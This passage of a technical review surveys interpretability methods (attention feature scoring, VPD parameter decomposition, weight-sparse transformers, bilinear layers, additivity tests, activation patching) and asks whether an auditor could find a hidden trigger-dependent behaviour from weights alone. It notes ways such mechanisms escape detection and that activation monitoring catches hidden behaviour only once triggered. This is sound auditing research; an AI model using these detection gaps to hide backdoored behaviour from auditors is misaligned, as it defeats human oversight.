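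*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each attention score into an average part and parts specific to the query and the key. In one example text, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports a case that is harder to interpret, in which attention depends on the balance between many positive and negative interactions. It also notes that the features a head copies may differ from those that attract its attention. An auditor who found a suspicious OV connection might therefore have to look for its trigger among different features.

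Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took the analysis furthest without using data. They calculated the QK scores between sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then applied softmax as if each feature were at a separate position. They flagged a feature on the query side if, for at least one head, its ten strongest keys received more than 95% of this simulated attention. On the key side, they looked for features that received a large share of attention from their ten strongest queries.

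To check these predictions, they removed flagged features on prompts that strongly activated them. In each of 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, they also removed an unflagged feature of similar size at the same position. Removing the flagged feature changed the predicted attention more in 93–100% of comparisons for queries and 88–98% for keys. The weights alone are therefore enough to identify features that are likely to steer attention, but not to determine how strongly a feature steers it on a given prompt, because no real prompt makes all the features compete at once and this test used only prompts on which the flagged feature was already very active.

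Researchers can find simpler structure when they choose in advance which property to look for. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which a query and a key either match on some property or don't. They averaged the product of the query and key vectors for each case, and the difference between the two averages isolated the directions that represent the property. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. One direction was enough to represent each of five categories, such as fruits or animals. Swapping two items' components along these directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, but not all of it, so the heads were also using something else. The method requires thousands of specially constructed prompts and a property chosen in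 advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't know which property to choose.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, score whole heads and MLP layers instead of features. They treat both as lookup tables, in which the input selects entries and the component outputs a weighted sum of them. For attention, the score from an earlier component c to a later head is

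standard deviation over positions j of xᵢᵀ W cⱼ

where cⱼ is what the component wrote at position j. They use the standard deviation because a component that raises every position's score equally has no effect on attention. For an MLP layer, the score is the size of the component's contribution to the inputs of the layer's neurons.

They added up each component's scores over 1,000 sentences and compared the totals with how much perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose on other sentences when they removed the component. To remove it, they subtracted its output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across five models from 160 million parameters upwards, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

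The scores need no interventions, gradients or training, but each requires running the model on input data because both xᵢ and cⱼ are activations. When the method averages over sentences, it is a data-informed analysis. The correlations may overstate how well the method ranks components in general. Chen and colleagues tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than components with similar scores. Because each total covers all later heads or MLP layers, the test also provides little evidence about whether the score of an individual connection is accurate.

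The scores also form a graph that can be used to trace individual predictions. Chen and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Bob handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Alice". Earlier research had found that some heads copy a name to the output, while others change the copying heads' queries so that they don't copy the repeated name. In the graph, the heads that prevent this copying had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the copying heads' queries, but only 10 among the inputs to their keys.

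But components in the first layer also ranked highly, and they still did when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues had to compare matched sentences with and without the repetition to tell these constant contributions from the task-specific ones. An auditor cannot make that comparison for a hidden behaviour without already knowing what triggers it.

### Holding the attention pattern fixed

None of these scores directly measures how much of a change in behaviour comes from a change in attention. For one head and two prompts of the same length, the change in output splits exactly into three parts:

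Σⱼ Aⱼ M(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) + Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) M xⱼ + Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) M(x′ⱼ − xⱼ)

The prime marks the second prompt. The first part comes from new content at the positions the head already attended to. The second part comes from the head attending to different positions while the content stays the same. The third is the interaction between these two changes. If a researcher runs the second prompt with the first prompt's attention pattern, only the first part remains.

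*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong option. In the Llama-3 model studied, head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect. Restoring the head's whole output from the prompt without persuasion raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, 89% as much. The head copies whichever option it attends to, so the persuasive passage works mainly by changing which option the head attends to.

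Sun and colleagues traced this change to a single direction in the representations of the options. They approximated the head's score for position j as

(u · xᵢ) × c × (v · xⱼ)

where u and v are fixed directions and c is a constant. The option with the largest v · xⱼ gets the most attention, and earlier heads that read the keywords in the persuasive passage alter this quantity. When the researchers patched those earlier heads but held the later heads' attention fixed, the change in the answer largely disappeared.

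The paper describes the error as a context-dependent computation rather than something statically encoded in the weights. The weights still determine that computation completely, but the OV half of this head would look like harmless copying if examined alone. The 89% figure comes from multiple-choice questions selected because persuasion changed the answer, so it may not apply to other behaviour.

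A related experiment suggests that this kind of routing also occurs outside persuasion. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations at one of ten positions and asked the model which position they had altered. One or two attention heads in each model helped to select the answer. When the researchers redirected those heads' attention to another position, that position became the most frequent answer. This happened in all three models they tested, which had 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, though less reliably in the largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the head that helped to select the answer was again head 24 of layer 17.

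Attention patterns can also carry the effects of further training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran the same questions through two versions each of a Tulu and an OLMo model, where the versions responded differently to misleading cues. Giving one version the other's attention patterns in a band of middle layers transferred about 72% of the difference in behaviour in Tulu (57 questions) and 61% in OLMo (54 questions). Swapping patterns in most other sets of layers had little effect, but two randomly chosen sets in Tulu worked about as well as the middle band, so the band failed a test the researchers had set in advance for showing that it was special. Both sets included layer 17, which the researchers then separated from the band and tested again, so the circuit's boundaries are less certain than its rough location.

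These experiments all concern behaviour that researchers already knew to depend on context. On ordinary text, some heads' attention patterns hardly depend on the words. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, selected the heads whose attention varied least across texts and replaced each one's pattern with a fixed average that depended only on position. The heads still copied information from the current prompt, so their output still varied with the prompt.

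In a 124-million-parameter model, fixing the attention patterns of 25% of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77%. The other weights had time to adapt, so the model could learn to manage with fixed patterns. Fixing the same share after training raised perplexity by 8.2%, or about 0.08 nats per token, and this result is more relevant to auditing a finished model. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues did not retrain, fixing 10% of the heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points, and fixing more of them lowered it further.

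For heads like these, an analyst could treat attention as approximately constant and combine it with the OV weights into fixed connections. But Li and colleagues needed text to find these heads, using 32 sequences for the smaller model and 512 for Qwen3-4B. A head that attends in the same way on all of those sequences could still attend differently when a prompt contains a trigger that was absent from them.

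## Can weights be split into parts that mean the same on every input?

Some of a model's apparent dependence on context may come from the units that researchers choose to study. Attention heads and individual weights are convenient to study because the architecture defines them, but nothing in training makes each of them do a single job. In the "exactly one present" example from genetics, replacing one variable with a better one turned a pure interaction into a purely additive effect. Researchers hope that, in the right coordinates, a part of a language model that seems to change roles from prompt to prompt can similarly be separated into several parts with one stable role each. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the ambition as reading a network the way people read a computer program, but warns that even perfect features would leave interference weights.

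Suppose a weight matrix is the sum of two mechanisms, one for French text and one for code. If the French mechanism contributes 0.5 to an entry and the code mechanism contributes 0.3, the entry is 0.8. Deleting it damages both mechanisms, so the weight appears to have two roles. If the contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, the entry is zero and there appears to be no connection. Someone who could recover the two mechanisms would find that each does one thing.

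### Splitting the weights themselves

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders look for better coordinates in a model's activations. Parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. The most developed version is VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a small language model. It writes each weight matrix as

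W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, which the researchers call a subcomponent. It reads one direction, v_c, from its input x and writes one direction, u_c, so it contributes (v_c · x) u_c to the output. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms that share dimensions.

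There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for one in which any given input needs only a few subcomponents, and in which the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Training works as follows:

1. A second network takes in the model's activations on a text and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, which can have any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Δ always has importance 0.
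3. The model runs with the masked weights, and the method compares its output with the original. Some masks are random. An optimisation procedure chooses others to do as much damage as possible, which is the adversarial part.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to keep the output the same while making the total importance as small as possible. An extra penalty on subcomponents that are often important encourages the method to split up any that combine several mechanisms.

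The requirement about combinations rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. A method could create a separate component for every training text, choose its weights to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it as unimportant on every other text. This lookup table would reveal nothing about how the model works, but it would pass a test that only removed all the unimportant components at once. It fails when the test leaves some unimportant components in, because they interfere with the component for the current text.

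The requirement also detects parts that cancel each other out. In SmolLM2-1.7B, removing one row of a layer did severe harm, but removing it together with a second row did little harm. If we only tested removing both, we would wrongly conclude that neither row mattered.

VPD is the third method in a series. The first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), learned components that each spanned all of a model's parameters, so every component took as much memory as the model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called APD impractical because it needed so much computation and was so sensitive to training settings. Their replacement, SPD, introduced rank-one subcomponents, the importance network and random masks. They tested it mainly on toy models, and other researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. VPD added the adversarial masks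 and the penalty on frequent use.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when they ran it with the subcomponents but without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

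| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 21%. That is a good result for a description that uses 2% of the available parts, but such a description could easily miss rare behaviour.

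The adversarial tests were less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the original model's output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents have a large effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think it should be complete, since an adversary can also exploit random interference that almost never matters in practice. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

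There is better evidence that the subcomponents are not arbitrary. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, because broad features split into narrower ones. The researchers also ran an automated test in which a language model had to spot the odd text out. After they filtered out uses of low importance, the subcomponents were about as coherent on this test as the features of ordinary transcoders.

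Some subcomponents still seem to have more than one meaning. One in the first MLP layer is important for female names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

The larger problem for an auditor is that VPD uses the training corpus to choose its parts, even though those parts exist on every input. If a mechanism operates only after a trigger that the corpus lacks, removing it never changes the output during training. VPD therefore doesn't have to isolate the mechanism, which can end up in Δ or scattered across subcomponents with zero importance.

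### Static and data-dependent interactions

Subcomponents are particularly useful in attention layers, where a computation can be spread across several heads. Take subcomponent *a* of the query matrix and subcomponent *b* of the key matrix. Their contribution to one head's attention score, when the query is at position i and the key is at position j, is

(v_a · xᵢ) × (u_aᵀ R u_b) × (v_b · xⱼ)

where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Bushnaq and colleagues call this the data-dependent interaction strength. Adding it up over all pairs gives the head's attention score, apart from anything in Δ.

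The static interaction strength replaces the two activations with fixed quantities:

± ‖v_a‖ × (u_aᵀ R u_b) × ‖v_b‖

The lengths of v_a and v_b put different pairs on a common scale, but the weights alone do not determine the sign. Reversing both u_a and v_a leaves the subcomponent unchanged but flips the sign of the middle term. Whether the pair usually raises or lowers attention therefore depends on whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative. The researchers say they "cheat slightly" by taking this sign from the average activation on tokens where the subcomponent is important. So even the static measure uses a little data, in addition to the data used to learn the subcomponents.

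For one pair of subcomponents in the second attention layer, the static interaction describes what they do on nearly every prompt, because both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

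Another query subcomponent in the same layer depends much more on context. It is strongly active on most copula verbs, which are verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains" that link a subject to a description. But it usually matters to the output only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "There is a theorem". In "he was excited", it is active but unimportant to the output.

The static interactions explain why. This query subcomponent connects strongly to two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words appears earlier in the text, the query has nothing to match. The detector is also fairly crude, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

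The query subcomponent has a stable meaning, and researchers can see its possible partners in the static connections, though its effect still depends on whether a partner is present. The decomposition lets researchers name the parts whose interaction makes the effect depend on context, but it does not remove that interaction.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has a stable role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found several subcomponents in the third MLP layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but had little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction that one of these subcomponents reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

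The researchers compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. They trained the LoRA updates to produce the same change while leaving other predictions alone. An update trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text across the whole dataset more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

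The researchers say they cherry-picked the emoticon task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They also needed text that activated the subcomponent to identify it. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later hackathon project on the same model, improved performance by restricting fine-tuning to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both results suggest that some subcomponents correspond to real structure in the model, though neither shows how common such cases are.

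### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also get simpler parts by training a model so that its original weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

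They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. The first signal determines where a later attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The main components of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could understand such circuits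 without task-specific data, although they found this one by starting from the task.

A second circuit decides how to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. In a longer list, the same number of brackets produces a weaker average, so the researchers predicted that the model would start to misjudge how deeply the list is nested. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on different inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than good performance on the original task.

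The sparse models this method requires are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect such models to match the best dense ones. They have also tried training a sparse model together with translators that map between its activations and those of an existing dense model, but they call the results preliminary.

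### Can a single weight have one explanation?

A small circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether one short explanation could cover everything a weight does. The researchers deleted a weight, found the places in a corpus where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places.

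They then deleted the weight everywhere except at the positions the program selected as important. For an explanation to count as good, keeping the weight at those positions had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Keeping it only at the other positions could recover no more than 25%, and the program could select at most half of all positions. The final test repeated this on ten new samples of text.

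| Model | Nonzero weights explained on the original text | Explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so comparing them supports the idea that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain. The drop from the first column to the second shows that an explanation can easily fit one sample of text by accident, especially in dense models.

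Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the programs mostly checked one token or its immediate neighbours. They could not easily express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string" and could not test for meaning. Weights with large effects also did better, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

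The explanations that passed could be more precise than a description of the whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate explanations, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

These explanations describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The new text also came from the same distribution as the original, so the test does not show that a weight keeps its role on unusual prompts.

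### Small circuits can be misleading

The circuits in sparse models may also be less faithful than they look. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated much of Gao and colleagues' work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked sensible. Drori then used the same search procedure to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 units for the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she".

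The search had found parts that could solve the task together once everything else was removed, but the full model did not necessarily use them that way. Some units changed meaning. For example, one was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the reduced one. In another circuit, the attention head originally attended mainly to the character's name. In the reduced model it attended equally to every token, which worked because the copied signal was weak everywhere except at the name.

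Such a circuit can also generalise differently from the model. Drori used sentences with two characters in which the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first character's gender. During the search, the two characters always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second character. When both characters had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

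Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average activations. Zeroing produced smaller circuits, but Drori suspects averages might have given more faithful ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem with VPD's subcomponents. After "The princess lost", their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping six subcomponents and removing almost everything else raised this to 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could promote "her" but could not suppress the pathways that promote other words.

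When the circuit had to withstand adversarial masks, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The researchers traced the two main pathways, one carrying information about gender and the other detecting the verb, but did not try to explain the rest. If predicting one pronoun in a 67-million-parameter model takes 150 parts, faithful explanations may need many more parts than the circuits researchers usually present.

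### Building the interactions into the formula

A different approach accepts that parts interact and tries to make the interactions easy to read. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the nonlinear function, so its output k is

yₖ = Σᵢ oₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀ Bₖ x

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the input vectors of hidden unit i, oₖᵢ is its output weight, and Bₖ = Σᵢ oₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ. This is the same combined matrix that Tzanakakis and colleagues calculated for layers with the nonlinear function, where it gives only part of the picture. In a bilinear layer it determines the output exactly.

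If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ have strengths s₁ and s₂, their interaction is

s₁s₂ (d₁ᵀ Bₖ d₂ + d₂ᵀ Bₖ d₁)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights and the feature directions, so it stays the same whatever other features are active. In an ordinary MLP layer, other features can change how these two interact by switching a neuron on or off.

One hidden unit is enough to compute the "exactly one present" rule. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. This expands to x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂, so an analyst can read the interaction of −2 from the weights. As in genetics, the share of variance that this interaction explains still depends on how often each feature occurs.

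*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* mentions Pearce and colleagues' analyses of bilinear layers among the methods that extract circuits from weight matrices, but says that these methods start from a known behaviour and do not give a global account of the model. Depth adds another difficulty, because one bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, but a stack of two can produce products of four inputs and a stack of four can produce products of sixteen. Using bilinear layers also leaves the softmax in attention. A model that already has ordinary MLP layers would need retraining, or an approximation, before anyone could read it this way.

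PolySAE applies a similar idea to the features themselves. A standard sparse autoencoder only adds features together, so if two of them produce something new in combination, it needs a third feature for the combination. PolySAE adds product terms between features. With pairs only, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_a s_a d_a + Σ_{a<b} s_a s_b d_ab

where d_ab is the extra direction that appears when features a and b are both active. With 4,096 features there are about 8.4 million pairs, so any practical version has to restrict the product terms. The choice between a product term and a third feature is again a choice of coordinates, and the same activation can look like an interaction in one description and a single additive part in the other. Neither description explains which weights produced the activation.

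### Where the programme stands

Researchers disagree about what these methods can achieve. Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD in *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), calling parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use on models that people care about. The published evidence comes from a model about half the size of GPT-2 Small, and the paper lists scaling, adversarial robustness and the importance network as needing work. It also notes that its diagrams show how strongly parts influence one another on a prompt, but not the functions that connect them.

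In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from the company Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether researchers need new coordinates. The essay argues that ordinary problems with architecture and weak tools made neurons look more tangled than they were. After making some standard architectural improvements to an image model, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The essay extends the argument to language models but presents it as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a neuron with a clear meaning can still have different effects in different contexts, as the copula subcomponent does.

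Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Google DeepMind team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

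Lindsey's reasons for the change of priorities include recent cases of misbehaviour that needed investigation and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are about what safety work needs now, so the change is at most weak evidence that decomposition cannot work. One new priority is monitoring a model's activations directly, which can catch a hidden behaviour only once an input has triggered it.

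## How much of the effect of removing internal parts is additive?

The effect of removing a part can depend on which other parts are still working, even when the part has a clear role. Researchers measure this by removing parts in many combinations and comparing each combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. The sum is often a good prediction for features in a model's later layers, but it can be far off for groups of attention heads that compensate when others in the group are removed.

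### Fitting a sum to many removals

In 2024 Shah, Ilyas and Madry introduced COAR (Component Attribution via Regression), which is close to Fisher's regression with components in place of alleles. COAR removes random sets of components and fits a formula that gives each component one fixed effect on the output. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, describe COAR's predictions as accurate but point out that many such methods assume additive effects. They extend the approach to interactions, in transformers that classify the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They train a second network to imitate how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the particles, and treat that network's second and third derivatives as two-way and three-way interactions. Because they change the input rather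 than remove components, their results don't show how much of the effect of removal is additive.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this for the features of sparse autoencoders. On a single prompt, they keep or remove features in random combinations and record a number that represents the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. Their SAE Additivity Residual is

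SAR₁ = variance that the best sum of single-feature effects leaves unexplained / total variance

In the language of genetics, this is one minus the additive share. SAR₂ is the same quantity when the formula also has a term for every pair of features. If each feature stays in with probability p, independently of the others, then

SAR₁ = Σ_B [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average interaction among B)² / V

where the sum covers every set B of two or more features, |B| is the number of features in the set, and V is the total variance.

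The "both present" rule has one pair, with an interaction of 1. At p = 0.5 the numerator is 1/16 and the total variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is one third. A behaviour that requires both features, and shows no trace of either alone, would therefore still count as two-thirds additive. The "exactly one present" rule would have an SAR₁ of 1, so it would not count as additive at all.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the activation vector at one layer and one token position and chose the 16 features most active in it. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of these features, keeping each feature half of the time. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They then fitted the additive formula to 256 of the sampled subsets and tested it on the other 128. The table gives the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts for each behaviour,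 at one fairly late layer in each of the three main models.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
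| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

A sum of single-feature effects therefore explained between about 92% and 98% of the variance. The residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested, but any curvature in the rest of the network is enough to cause that. Adding pairwise effects improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets for every model and behaviour in the table, raising the average rank correlation from an already high 0.978 to 0.996.

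These results support input-free analysis less than they appear to. The researchers fitted a new formula for every prompt, so a feature's effect could be perfectly additive on each prompt and still change from one prompt to the next. The 16 features are also all at the same token position, so the experiment mostly can't detect interactions in which a feature at one position determines how much an attention head copies from a feature at another.

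### The choice of parts and the layer

The same activation can be split into parts in many ways. To check whether SAE features are a good choice, Ma and colleagues compared them with random rotations, in which each part is a blend of the 16 feature contributions. The blends span the same space and add up to the same total, so only the way of dividing the activation changes.

The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 2.2% with the features and 12.0% with the rotated parts. For comparing numbers in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't directly reward additive effects on the output, so the gap is some evidence that the features match the way later layers use the activation. However, the rotated parts are random blends, which are an easy standard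 to beat.

The residual fell between the earliest and latest layers tested in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose from 20% to 26%. At the earliest layers tested in the three main models, residuals for copying, factual recall and choosing the recipient ranged from 11% to 28%. For comparing numbers, the residual at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B was 32%, about what a pure "both present" rule would produce.

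The fall could be due to better features in later layers, or to there being less computation left between those layers and the output. The residuals of the rotated parts also fell in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that having less computation left is at least part of the reason.

Steering gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published feature directions for Llama-3.1-8B, each added at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39%, some of which may be error from estimating 137 coefficients with 512 combinations.

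Unlike the removal tests, that experiment adds new content to the activations, can change 16 layers at once, and measures accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes. A small change to the activations may not affect the top answer until a second is added, so accuracy can show an interaction even where the effects on the logits are additive. The results do not show how much each difference contributes.

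### The interaction inside activation patching

Testing hundreds of subsets on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so most research on circuits ranks components by patching them one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual version of this test contains a hidden interaction.

Patching compares an original prompt with a contrast prompt. Write Y₁₁ for the output score on the original prompt and Y₀₀ for the score on the contrast prompt. In the two mixed runs, the first subscript gives the prompt that the rest of the model runs on, and the second gives the prompt that supplies the component's activation. There are two ways to measure the component's effect:

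- Noising starts from the original prompt and puts in the component's activation from the contrast prompt. The effect is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀.
- Denoising starts from the contrast prompt and restores the component's original activation. The effect is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀.

The difference between them is

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Geneticists use this formula for functional epistasis between two sites. Here, one site is the component and the other is everything that bypasses it. A transformer always has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every head and MLP layer. Noising is the more common method, and the effect it measures equals the denoising effect plus the interaction.

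The interaction can be larger than the effect a researcher reports. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose the recipient in sentences like the earlier one about Alice, Bob and a drink. Some heads in this circuit, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. For one of them, the effect on the logit difference is 2.575 by denoising and only 0.294 by noising, so the interaction is −2.281. The head adds much less when the rest of the model is already processing the original prompt. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

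The pattern is reversed for nine heads in the circuit that help detect the repeated name and pass on its position. Their measured effects are close to zero under denoising, because restoring one of them achieves little while the rest of the model is processing a prompt with no repeated name. Under noising, all nine rank among the top 26. Each method therefore misses heads that the other finds.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

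|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and C is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear in that region. It can be larger when the two prompts differ more.

The agreement between the two rankings of attention heads follows this pattern. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the contrast prompt changes one word from singular to plural. For the recipient task, it was 0.919 when the contrast prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used different names with no repetition. Only the contrast prompt changed between these two cases, so it must explain the difference. With the larger contrast, the correlation fell to 0.15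 in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). On a task of completing a year with a later one, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

Researchers can therefore make patching look more reliable by choosing a contrast close to the original prompt, but they may miss part of the mechanism. For example, swapping two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts. Under noising with that contrast, all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help track the repetition, fall out of the top 26. One of them ranks second with the larger contrast.

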